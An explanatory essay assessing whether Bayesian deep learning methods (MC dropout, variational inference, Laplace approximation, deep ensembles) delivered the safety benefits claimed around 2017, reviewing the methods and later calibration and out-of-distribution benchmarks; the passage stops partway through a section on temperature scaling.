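# Did Bayesian Deep Learning Deliver the Safety Benefits It Promised Around 2017?

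## What did Bayesian deep learning promise for safety?

Bayesian deep learning combines neural networks with Bayesian probability theory. An ordinary neural network has a single set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the network's answers fit the examples. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over those weights instead. The distribution starts out broad, and training narrows it to the weights that explain the data reasonably well. The result is called the posterior. If plausible weights lead to different predictions for an input, the training data aren't enough to determine the right answer. The idea dates from the early 1990s. It returned in the mid-2010s with approximations that required little enough computation for large networks, and around 2017 researchers at Cambridge, including Yarin Gal and Alex Kendall, presented it as a way to make AI systems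 safer.

Kendall and Gal (2017) open *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* with two accidents that motivated their work. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. They attribute the crash to a perception system that confused the trailer's white side with bright sky. Their second example is the Google Photos app, which labelled two Black people as gorillas in 2015. They write that if both algorithms had assigned high uncertainty to these outputs, the systems might have been able to make better decisions and "likely avoid disaster". In the last paragraph, they claim more firmly that real-time Bayesian tools could have averted both incidents.

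The crash is a less clear example than that. *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), a report from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes an emergency-braking system that braked only when radar and camera agreed. The camera's software recognised vehicles using a large set of pictures of their rear ends, and the radar looked for vehicles travelling in the same direction as the Tesla. A trailer crossing the road fitted neither description. NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, and none reported a system designed to brake for crossing traffic. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, named the truck driver's failure to yield as part of the probable cause. According to New Equipment Digest, it also found that Tesla's system was not designed to identify the truck and could not. An uncertainty estimate might have marked the trailer as unfamiliar, but engineers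 would still have had to decide how the car should respond to unfamiliar objects, and they had built these systems to avoid braking for false alarms.

CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans* reports that Jacky Alciné, a Brooklyn programmer, posted a screenshot of the Google Photos label and heard within hours that a fix was coming. Google stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla, a blunter remedy than an uncertainty estimate. A 2023 New York Times article in the AI Incident Database said technology companies still feared repeating the mistake. Kendall and Gal ran no experiment on either system, so their claim about both is a conjecture.

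### What a classifier's confidence means

Take a road-scene classifier, a network that assigns each patch of a camera image to one class from a fixed list: road, vehicle, sky, building and so on. The network first computes a score f for every class. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

p(class c) = exp(f_c) / Σ_k exp(f_k)

If a patch scores 4 for sky, 1 for vehicle and 0 for building, the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The highest probability, here 0.936, is the softmax confidence.

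People often mistake this number for a measure of how well founded the answer is. Gal (2016) complained of this in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, the doctoral thesis that became the main text of the movement. The probabilities cover only the classes on the list, so they leave no room for "none of these". They can also grow more extreme the further an input lies from the training data. If a network doubles the three scores above, as it may when it extrapolates along a straight line, its confidence in sky rises from 0.936 to 0.997 without any new evidence. Gal's example is a website that identifies dog breeds and receives a photograph of a cat. The site will name a breed, and Gal wanted any such answer to come with a warning that the picture lies outside the data the site learned from.

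The cat is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning it comes from a different source than the training data. For a road-scene classifier trained on dry streets in one town, a photograph of a kitchen is a "far" OOD input and an unusual kind of lorry is a "near" one. Near inputs matter more on a road. Fog instead causes covariate shift, which changes how the inputs look but not their correct labels (a car in fog is still a car). A classifier can in principle answer correctly under covariate shift, but not when the object belongs to a class missing from its list.

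An uncertainty score can be judged by its calibration and by how well it separates correct predictions from wrong ones. A network is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that of all the patches it labels with probability 0.9, nine in ten are labelled correctly. A calibrated network can still be useless for flagging errors. If it assigns 0.9 to every patch and is right nine times in ten, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether a label is right or wrong.

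The AUROC, by contrast, measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD patch gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen ordinary patch, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Researchers also use it to measure how well uncertainty scores rank wrong answers above right ones. Where unfamiliar inputs are rare, a detector with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. If one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, a detector that catches 95 per cent of those frames and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others will produce about a hundred false alarms for every true one.

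The Bayesian proposal also depends on distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and would remain even if the right model were known. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more training data reduces it. Gal's 2017 talk, *Bayesian Deep Learning*, separates the two with a small example, adapted here from cats and dogs to vehicle and sky. A Bayesian network classifies the same image patch several times, each time with different plausible weights. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread across the classes. With two classes, it ranges from 0 bits for a certain answer to 1 bit for an even split. The epistemic part is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions.

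| Predictions over repeated runs (vehicle, sky) | Average | Total uncertainty | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) every time | (1, 0) | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| (0.5, 0.5) every time | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) in turn | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The lower two rows have the same average, so confidence in the averaged answer cannot distinguish them. When every run gives even odds, the patch is ambiguous under all the plausible models, and a better camera might help. When the runs give conflicting answers, the plausible models differ on what such a patch is, and more examples might help. Only this disagreement between models is supposed to reveal an unfamiliar input.

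The Tesla crash shows how hard it is to apply the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Kendall and Gal give a featureless wall as an example of high aleatoric uncertainty, and a white trailer in glare is similar. But by NHTSA's account, the trailer was hard to recognize because the camera's reference pictures showed vehicles from behind, which made the view unfamiliar. The two explanations call for different warning signals, because Kendall and Gal also report that aleatoric uncertainty does not rise on inputs unlike the training data.

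### From knowing to acting

Amodei, Olah and colleagues had already listed distributional shift among the practical risks of machine learning in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Distributional shift occurs when a model is trained on one distribution of inputs and then used on another, where few or no correct labels are available. They wanted such a model to often perform well on the new distribution and to detect "when it is performing badly". In their examples, a cleaning robot trained in factories uses harsh chemicals in an office or tries to wash the office pets, and a medical classifier gives a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the case for inspection. They also worried that safety checks that rely on learned perception, such as a check on whether the route ahead looks clear, can fail silently on unfamiliar data.

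Amodei and colleagues surveyed several remedies without singling out Bayesian neural networks, and they were guarded about the family of methods to which these networks belong. They thought it worth testing whether retraining a network on resampled data, to see how much its weights vary, could estimate its performance on new data. But most methods in this family assume covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change while their relation to the labels stays the same. Amodei and colleagues called this assumption very strong and untestable, since testing it requires labels that are missing after deployment. A standard Bayesian neural network has the same limitation, because its posterior describes how labels depended on inputs in the training data and does not reflect later changes in that relation.

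Gal's thesis based its safety programme on the problem of models making errors without warning. He focused on ordinary trained models whose wrong outputs could endanger life, and distinguished this from the study of self-taught agents that exploit flaws in their reward. A doctor reading a scan with an automated system would learn when the system was "essentially guessing at random". A car that could not tell sky from vehicle would alert the driver to take the wheel. In a power plant or on a trading floor, uncertain cases would go to a person, or from a fast, simple model to a slower, better one.

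In selective prediction, a model answers only when it is confident enough, and its coverage is the share of cases it answers. Deferral means passing the remaining cases to a person or another system. Suppose the road-scene classifier mislabels 50 patches in 1,000, and 40 of those 50 are among the 100 patches with the highest uncertainty. At 90 per cent coverage it makes 10 mistakes in 900, or 1.1 per cent, down from 5 per cent. The effect on safety depends on how well the other 100 patches are handled. If a person labels them and gets 10 wrong, the total falls from 50 mistakes to 20. If the patches are as hard for people as for networks, and the person has only a second to look and gets 45 wrong, the total rises to 55, which is worse than the classifier alone.

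On a road, there may be too little time for an uncertain system to ask the driver for help. Amodei and colleagues had already observed that asking a person may not be an option when a decision is urgent, and that it may be unclear what to ask. NHTSA estimated that the trailer in Florida should have been visible for at least seven seconds, during which the car would travel about 230 metres at its set speed of 74 miles an hour. In that time, the system would have had to detect its uncertainty and alert the driver, who would then have had to understand the scene and brake.

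### From the camera to the brakes

In *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, McAllister, Gal and colleagues (2017) worked out how a self-driving car might use its uncertainty without waiting for a person. The car's software is typically a chain of components. Perception identifies and locates objects, prediction estimates how they will move, and a decision component chooses the route and operates the controls. They argue that making each component more accurate is necessary but not sufficient, because the mistakes of one component become the inputs of the next.

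McAllister and colleagues' remedy begins with epistemic uncertainty, which they describe as a measure of "familiarity", meaning how close a new situation is to those in the training data. Each component should accept the uncertainty of the one before it and pass on its own, so that components exchange probability distributions instead of single answers. Roboticists had long worked with probabilistic outputs, but probabilistic inputs were much rarer, and the group knew of no work on them for traffic prediction. They preferred Bayesian networks to ensembles (groups of separately trained networks) because, they argued, the uncertainties of ensembles do not necessarily combine in a meaningful way, but they gave no experimental evidence for this.

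In the paper's central hypothetical, a self-driving car approaches an intersection while an oncoming car prepares to turn across its path. The perception component detects the other car but misses that it is in the turning lane and that its indicator is flashing. If the system passes on only its best guesses, the prediction component receives "car, not signalling" and predicts that the car will drive straight on. The decision component then treats the road as clear, and the cars collide. A Bayesian system may make the same mistakes about the lane and indicator, but it passes on probabilities, which the prediction component uses to calculate the chance that the other car will block the way. The decision component accounts for the whole range of possible movements and avoids the crash.

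The argument assumes that the perception stage's output reflects its uncertainty, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose perception gives a probability of 0.3 that a car's indicator is flashing, and that 90 per cent of cars with a flashing indicator turn, compared with 1 per cent of the others. The chance of a turn is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 28 per cent, and any sensible planner would slow down. If perception instead wrongly gives the flashing indicator a probability of 0.001, the chance of a turn drops to about 1 per cent, and careful calculation in the later stages doesn't correct the error.

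The thought experiment also makes an unfair comparison, because the system that does worse discards its probabilities. An ordinary network could pass its softmax outputs down the same chain. The case for Bayesian methods in particular depends on their probabilities being better than softmax ones in unfamiliar scenes, which a thought experiment cannot establish.

McAllister and colleagues recommend Bayesian decision theory for the last stage. With this approach, the car would weigh each action's possible outcomes by their probability and pick the action with the best expected result. It could also act to reduce its uncertainty, for instance by moving to get a better view. The researchers acknowledge that caution has a downside, because a car that minimised only the risk of collision would never leave its parking space.

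They acknowledged that drawing many samples from a network was too slow for real-time use and that the available approximations could understate uncertainty. They also asked whether effort is better spent on improving the uncertainty estimate or the model, and admitted that the two are hard to separate. That question has persisted in the field. Kendall's conference slides for McAllister and colleagues list some of the same open problems but conclude less cautiously that "Deep learning is not enough". In his talks, Gal added the hope that uncertainty might expose adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a network. The slides that Kendall and Gal showed in December 2017 presented this use alongside anomaly detection.

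### Five claims to test

The promise includes several claims that can succeed or fail separately. The fair baseline for each is an ordinary network that uses similar compute and softmax confidence. If we compared Bayesian methods with a network that had no uncertainty estimate, we would credit them with gains that scores requiring less compute also bring.

1. **Uncertainty stays calibrated when the data shift.** Test a classifier from clear daytime roads on fog and darkness of growing severity. If its stated probabilities keep matching its accuracy, and do so better than the rival's, the claim gains support. It fails if accuracy drops while confidence stays high. Good calibration on more clear daytime roads is beside the point.

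2. **Epistemic uncertainty flags OOD inputs.** The telling evidence is a higher AUROC than softmax confidence achieves on near OOD inputs, such as unusual vehicles. Success on far ones counts for little, and Kendall and Gal's first test was of that kind: they showed indoor scenes to a network that had learned from roads. If simple scores do as well, something is being detected, but the Bayesian part is not what detects it.

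3. **Deferring uncertain cases makes the whole system safer.** A lower error rate on the cases the machine keeps is not enough. A proper test counts the mistakes of machine and person together, at a workload and speed that occur in practice. Evidence against would be people who do no better on the deferred cases, or who stop attending after too many false alarms.

4. **Uncertainty can be passed through a pipeline to better decisions.** This needs trials of whole systems, in simulation or on roads, with fewer collisions at a similar pace of travel. The claim is in trouble if the same pipeline does equally well on softmax probabilities, or if the car becomes safer only by stopping more often.

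5. **All this is affordable in real time.** Kendall and Gal needed 150 milliseconds for one image, and fifty samples often made a network fifty times slower, which comes to 7.5 seconds. McAllister and colleagues put the useful horizon for predicting traffic at about 3.3 seconds. A method that kept most of the benefit at roughly the cost of a single run would support the claim. It would count against it if the same computing power, spent on a larger ordinary network, prevented more errors.

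## How do these methods measure what a network does not know?

Epistemic uncertainty comes from disagreement among plausible sets of weights, so every method needs a way to find such sets. Bayes' rule defines how plausible each one is, given the training data D:

p(W | D) = p(D | W) × p(W) / p(D)

W stands for all the weights of a network together. The prior, p(W), is their probability before training, usually a bell curve around zero for each weight. The likelihood, p(D | W), is the probability that a network with those weights gives to the correct training labels. The denominator, p(D), is the sum of prior times likelihood over every possible W, and it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. To classify a new input x, a Bayesian network averages the predictions y of all possible networks in proportion to their posterior probability:

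p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W) p(W | D) dW

Averaging predictions is easy with only two candidate networks, A and B. Suppose each has a prior probability of 0.5, and the training labels have a probability of 0.02 under A and 0.01 under B. The posterior probabilities are then 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. If A assigns a probability of 0.9 to an image patch showing a vehicle and B assigns 0.3, the average weighted by the posterior probabilities is 0.7.

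A real network has millions of weights, and trying just ten values for each of a million weights would mean comparing 10^1,000,000 networks. No formula can replace this comparison, because a network's output depends on its weights in too complicated a way. For both reasons, *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) calls the exact average intractable for networks of any practical size.

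Ordinary training avoids computing p(D) by looking only for the W with the highest posterior probability. The usual classification loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, and the usual penalty on large weights corresponds to a bell-shaped prior. But Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, calls this procedure "not at all Bayesian" because it uses only one set of weights. In Wilson's view, a method is Bayesian if it averages over many sets of weights. The practical methods all replace the integral with an average that a computer can calculate, and they differ in which networks they include.

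### Variational inference

Blundell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, substitute a simpler distribution, q, for the posterior. Each weight gets a mean μ and a spread σ in place of one fixed value, and training adjusts both to bring q as close as possible to the posterior. Their measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and positive when they differ. Nobody can compute the divergence from an unknown posterior, but minimising it is equivalent to minimising a cost that doesn't contain p(D):

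cost = KL(q ‖ prior) − E_q[log p(D | W)]

E_q is the average over weights drawn from q. The second term favours weights that fit the training labels, and on its own it would shrink every spread to zero around the best fit. The first term counteracts this by keeping q near the broad prior.

At each training step, the computer draws a random number ε from a standard bell curve for each weight and sets that weight to μ + σε. It runs the resulting network on some examples, computes the usual gradients, and uses them to adjust μ and σ. After training, each new draw of weights gives another plausible network.

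The method stores two numbers per weight, so a network that already fills a graphics processor would have to shrink by half to fit, as Gal notes in lecture slides from 2019. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Blundell and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with dropout.

The KL divergence also penalises q heavily for giving probability to weights that the posterior rules out, but only lightly for missing weights that are probable under the posterior. Suppose the posterior has two separate, equally probable regions of good weights. If q matches one and misses the other, the divergence is only 1 bit. The networks in the missing region may be the ones that would have made different predictions for an unfamiliar input, so the approximation tends to understate uncertainty. Gal acknowledges in his slides that the choice of divergence is partly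 for mathematical convenience and that a different one could lead to a different q, whereas exact Bayesian inference has only one right answer.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off random units in a network at each training step. It was already a common way to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits the quirks of its training examples too closely. Engineers normally turn dropout off once training ends, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. The network then processes the same input many times, with different units switched off each time. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread is the estimate of uncertainty.

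Switching off a unit during dropout has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero, so each run uses a random set of weights drawn from a distribution q. Gal and Ghahramani gave this a Bayesian interpretation by showing that standard dropout training, with a penalty on large weights, approximately minimises the variational cost for q. The posterior in their derivation is that of a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. The method was attractive in practice because people could get uncertainty estimates from existing dropout networks without retraining them. Researchers later disputed how closely q resembles a true posterior.

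In one demonstration, Gal and Ghahramani rotated a handwritten 1 through twelve positions and ran a network 100 times on each image. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the two images classified as 5, the probabilities varied enormously between runs. Gal and Ghahramani suggested sending such images to a person to label.

A second experiment used measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the end of the training data, an ordinary dropout network made a confident and nonsensical prediction. Monte Carlo dropout was also wrong, but it reported high uncertainty. How that uncertainty changed away from the data depended partly on the network's activation function, a design choice unrelated to the data. It kept growing with distance when the network used ReLU, which has no upper limit, but stayed bounded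 with tanh, whose output levels off.

Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 runs for their graphs but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate. They also expected the runs to happen in parallel, which would add no time.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that has finished ordinary training. The mathematics dates from the eighteenth century, and *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) credits David MacKay with the first extensive study of its use in neural networks, in 1992. The method measures how sharply the training loss rises when the weights move away from their final values. For a single weight w with final value w*, the loss nearby is roughly

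loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½h(w − w*)²

where h is the curvature. The posterior is proportional to exp(−loss), so near w* it looks like a bell curve with variance 1/h. If h is 100, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the data determine the weight quite precisely. If h is 1, the standard deviation is 1, and many values fit almost equally well.

For a whole network, the curvature is a table with a row and a column for every weight. Ten million weights would need 100 trillion entries, so researchers compress the table or apply the method to only some of the weights. In *Laplace Redux* (2021), Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues recommend treating only the last layer as uncertain, so the rest of the network still runs once per input.

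Daxberger and colleagues also tested the method on unfamiliar images. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and showed them images from other datasets. Their default Laplace method lowered average confidence on the unfamiliar images from 76 to 69 per cent, but the AUROC only rose from 0.921 to 0.922. Lower confidence on unfamiliar images doesn't help to detect them if confidence on familiar images falls too. A deep ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.940.

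The Laplace approximation describes only the weights near one solution, so it misses good weights elsewhere. Researchers still use it because it takes little compute. *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) applies it to models that link images and text, and *laplax* (2025) presents software for research on it.

### Deep ensembles

The simplest method does not use a distribution over weights. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several copies of the same network, five by default. Each copy starts from different random weights and trains on all the data in a different random order. The ensemble's prediction is the plain average of the copies' probabilities.

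Older ensemble methods often gave each member a random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made results worse, since such a sample contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples. Giving each network different random initial weights provided enough variety, because the networks then usually reach different solutions. Their method can also train each network on inputs altered slightly to increase its error, which helped on some datasets and mattered less as the ensemble grew.

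| Method | What it stores | Runs of the network per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | a mean and a spread for each weight | one per sample |
| Monte Carlo dropout | one ordinary network | one per sample, often 10 to 50 |
| Laplace approximation, last layer only | one ordinary network and the curvature of its last layer | about one |
| Deep ensemble | five ordinary networks | five |

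Daxberger and colleagues found that deep ensembles and variational inference took two to five times as long to train and use as a single network. The Laplace approximation added negligible time.

### Splitting the uncertainty

The entropy formula from Gal's 2017 talk splits the networks' uncertainty into two parts, whichever method supplies the networks. The average entropy of the separate predictions is the aleatoric part, and the rest of the total uncertainty is the epistemic part. The epistemic part is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much someone would expect to learn about the label by finding out which weights are right.

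If a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy of its prediction is 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) + 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01), or about 0.08 bits.

| Network A (vehicle, sky) | Network B (vehicle, sky) | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 bits |

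The first two rows show the familiar cases of ambiguity and disagreement, and the last row shows the dangerous case. Suppose the patch shows the side of a white trailer, neither network has seen anything like it, and both put the probability of sky at 0.99. The figures are the same as in the table, with the classes swapped. Total uncertainty is only 0.08 bits and epistemic uncertainty is zero, so neither measure gives any warning.

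Mutual information can be low even when an input is far from the data. Networks with the same architecture and training examples can make the same mistakes, and comparing the networks won't reveal those mistakes. Gal writes in his slides that mutual information is high "only when we are far away from data". Even if that is true, it doesn't mean that every input far from the data will produce a high value. Some researchers also dispute whether the formula separates two kinds of uncertainty.

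### Kendall and Gal's experiments

Kendall and Gal tested the distinction on two tasks: labelling every pixel of a scene and estimating the distance to whatever each pixel shows. For distances, variance takes the place of entropy. Their network produces two numbers for each pixel, a distance ŷ and a noise variance σ². The basic form of the training loss for a pixel with true distance y is

(y − ŷ)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²

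If the estimate is off by 2 and the network sets σ² to 1, the loss is 2. Setting σ² to 4 reduces it to about 1.2. But on a pixel with no error, raising σ² from 1 to 4 increases the loss from 0 to about 0.7. The network therefore learns to predict high noise where it usually makes large errors, without anyone labelling the noise. This predicted noise is the aleatoric uncertainty. To measure epistemic uncertainty, Kendall and Gal ran the network 50 times with Monte Carlo dropout and calculated the variance of the distance estimates.

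They trained networks on all, half or a quarter of the 400 training images in Make3D, which come with distances measured by a laser scanner. They tested every network on other Make3D images, and two of them also on indoor scenes from the NYUv2 dataset. The figures are averages over all test pixels.

| Training data | Test images | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Make3D | Make3D (familiar) | 0.485 | 2.78 |
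| Half of Make3D | Make3D (familiar) | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| A quarter of Make3D | Make3D (familiar) | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 (unfamiliar) | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| A quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 (unfamiliar) | 0.388 | 15.0 |

Epistemic variance behaved broadly as the theory predicts. It fell as training data increased and rose on unfamiliar scenes, while aleatoric variance changed little. But the network trained on a quarter of the data had higher epistemic variance on familiar images (7.73) than the one trained on all the data had on unfamiliar images (4.87). An alarm threshold of 4 would separate the familiar and unfamiliar averages for the network trained on all the data, but the average familiar image would set off the alarm for the other network. No single threshold would suit both networks, so engineers would have to set a new one after each round of training. The averages also don't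 show how much the scores of individual familiar and unfamiliar images overlap.

The gap was much wider when the task was to label pixels. For a network trained on CamVid, a dataset of road scenes, the average epistemic variance (in thousandths) was 1.36 on other road scenes and 11.8 on indoor scenes. With a quarter of the training data, the figures were 1.96 and 10.9, so a single threshold could have separated the road averages from the indoor ones. However, aleatoric entropy was also higher on the indoor scenes, at 0.264 compared with 0.111 on the road scenes. This conflicts with the paper's general statement that aleatoric uncertainty doesn't increase on unfamiliar data. It also suggests that the change might have been detectable without comparing networks, though the table doesn't include plain softmax confidence.

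Kendall and Gal measured how much accuracy improved on familiar test images when they discarded the most uncertain pixels. The curves for the two kinds of uncertainty were very similar, so both ranked pixels in much the same way. The paper suggests that a model with only one kind partly compensates for the missing one. On ordinary images, this weakens the case for basing deferral on an estimate that needs 50 runs, because the aleatoric estimate found mistakes about as well and adds almost no computation.

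Kendall and Gal also remark that large datasets mostly "explain away" epistemic uncertainty. On CamVid, their baseline network scored 67.1 on the standard measure of overlap between predicted and true regions. Modeling epistemic uncertainty alone raised the score to 67.2, modeling aleatoric uncertainty alone raised it to 67.4, and modeling both raised it to 67.5. CamVid has only 367 training images, but they contain about 63 million pixels at the resolution used. Kendall and Gal still considered epistemic uncertainty essential for safety, because even a large dataset doesn't remove uncertainty about situations it doesn't contain.

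Repeated runs caused a fifty-fold slowdown on their hardware, despite the hope that they would take no extra time. Their network had dropout in every part, so each sample meant running all of it again, and the graphics processor lacked the memory to run many copies at once. In networks with dropout only in the last few layers, the earlier layers need to run just once, so sampling takes much less computation.

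### The first tests of ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared deep ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout on inputs from classes missing from the training data. They tested networks trained on MNIST digits on images of letters, and networks trained on photographs of house numbers on CIFAR-10 images of objects. In both cases, the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction on the unfamiliar images rose as they added networks. Adding dropout runs had much less effect, and dropout still classified many letters as digits with near certainty.

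The researchers also mixed the digits with the letters and kept only predictions above a chosen confidence threshold. Every answer to a letter is wrong, so a good method should filter out more letters as the threshold rises. With dropout, accuracy stayed low even at high thresholds, and ensembles did considerably better. In a third experiment, they trained networks on the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and tested them on its other categories. Larger ensembles again showed more uncertainty about the unfamiliar classes.

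These results supported ensembles over dropout, but they are weaker evidence for the Bayesian explanation. The researchers scored the unfamiliar images by total entropy or by confidence, which a single network can also provide. They used disagreement between networks mainly to choose examples to inspect. Their measure of disagreement equals the epistemic part of the entropy formula multiplied by the number of networks. Among the letters, the networks agreed most about "I", which looks like a 1. This is a harmless example of the shared blind spot. House numbers also look very different from pictures of objects, so success at telling them apart doesn't establish that an ensemble would notice an unusual lorry.

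Ensembles also made fewer mistakes on familiar images. On the full ImageNet task, the error rate was 22.2 per cent for one network, 19.1 per cent for five and 18.7 per cent for ten. Some of an ensemble's apparent advantage in measuring uncertainty may therefore come from its higher accuracy.

### Are ensembles Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues offered ensembles as a "non-Bayesian" alternative and hoped that their results would draw researchers towards such methods. They distinguished averaging models from combining them. Bayesian averaging assumes that one set of weights is correct and averages over several only because the data haven't yet identified it. As data accumulate, the average converges on a single model, even if a mixture of two would predict better, whereas model combination keeps the mixture. They added that even exact Bayesian averaging offers no guarantee when the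 data shift.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, replied that deep ensembles belong on the Bayesian side of this distinction. The members share one architecture, and each is trained to find weights with high posterior probability. With enough data to determine a single solution, the members would converge on it, as a Bayesian average would.

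Their main argument is that the aim is to calculate the integral (the averaged prediction) accurately, which doesn't require a faithful map of the whole posterior. Good weights lie in separate regions, called basins because the training loss is low there. Networks from one basin often make similar predictions, so sampling more of them adds little to the average. Variational inference usually explores one basin thoroughly, while an ensemble takes one network from each of several.

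Wilson and Izmailov compared an ensemble of 50 networks with variational inference on a problem with one input and one output, small enough for a nearly exact answer. They obtained that answer by combining 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples weights in proportion to their posterior probability. The ensemble came closer to it than variational inference did. In the gaps between clusters of training data, the ensemble was suitably uncertain and variational inference was far too confident. Drawing more samples improved the ensemble but hardly changed the variational result.

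D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, objected that ordinary ensembles are not guaranteed to approach the true posterior, however many members they have. Several members can settle on the same solution, and diversity becomes harder to maintain as networks grow. Different weights don't ensure diversity either, because two networks with different weights can compute the same function. In their one-dimensional test, which also used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the reference, ordinary ensembles underestimated the uncertainty between data points. Wilson and Izmailov found nearly the opposite, so how well ensembles approximate the posterior seems to depend on the problem and the networks.

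D'Angelo and Fortuin's remedy adds to training a force that pushes ensemble members apart, either in their weights or in their predictions. They prove that with the right force on the weights, the ensemble approaches the true posterior as the number of members tends to infinity, but this provides little assurance for an ensemble of five.

Wilson and Izmailov's interpretation reasonably explains why averaging over different solutions helps. It doesn't make an ordinary ensemble an accurate approximation of the posterior, because the ensemble weights every member equally, regardless of how much posterior probability its basin contains. Wilson also concedes in both papers that training many networks takes a lot of computation, and that methods confined to one basin may be preferable for the same amount.

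The classification affects who gets credit for later results. In 2017, McAllister and colleagues explicitly preferred Bayesian networks to ensembles for self-driving cars. If ensembles turned out to work better, that would support the general idea of comparing plausible models but count against the methods the Cambridge group had recommended.

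## Did the methods flag unfamiliar inputs in later tests?

Later benchmarks tested calibration under covariate shift separately from the detection of out-of-distribution inputs. Ensembles and some Bayesian methods clearly improved calibration under shift. They improved detection much less when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the training data.

### Calibration on corrupted images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared seven methods on data that was increasingly different from the training data. They rotated and shifted handwritten digits, and scrambled entries in 37 million records of online adverts. They also corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each, which gave 80 corrupted versions of each test set.

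Their main measure was expected calibration error. They grouped predictions by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by group size. An error of 0.10 means confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average. The table gives the median error across the corrupted test sets and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the sets exceeded.

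| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Ordinary network, temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
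| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Ensembles did best overall. On ImageNet, their median error was less than a third of the ordinary network's. Dropout matched them on moderately corrupted CIFAR-10 images but fell behind on the most corrupted ones. Variational inference did best on the handwritten digits but badly on the adverts, and Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get working on ImageNet. Much of the field's early evidence had come from digits, but the ranking of methods on digits did not carry over to the other datasets.

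A well-calibrated classifier can still be useless, so the researchers also calculated the Brier score, which depends on both accuracy and calibration. It is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. On ImageNet, the median score was 0.667 for ensembles, 0.733 for the ordinary network and 0.754 for dropout. Dropout had brought confidence closer to accuracy, but its predictions were worse overall than the ordinary network's.

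To check whether size alone explained the ensembles' lead, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single CIFAR-10 networks. This improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium or heavy corruption. It was only a partial check, because a network twice as wide still takes less computation than ten networks. They also found that ensembles of five networks gave most of the benefit.

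Calibration got worse for every method, including ensembles, as the shift increased, so the claim that uncertainty stays calibrated was false. Some methods did stay better calibrated than an ordinary network on both image datasets. The evidence for this was weaker on the adverts, where the ensemble's median calibration error was 0.100, slightly higher than the ordinary network's 0.097.

### Why good calibration did not last

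Temperature scaling is the simplest example of why calibration on ordinary test data is a poor guide to how a method handles unfamiliar inputs. It divides a trained network's class scores by a constant, T, before the softmax. Engineers choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on ordinary examples held out from training.

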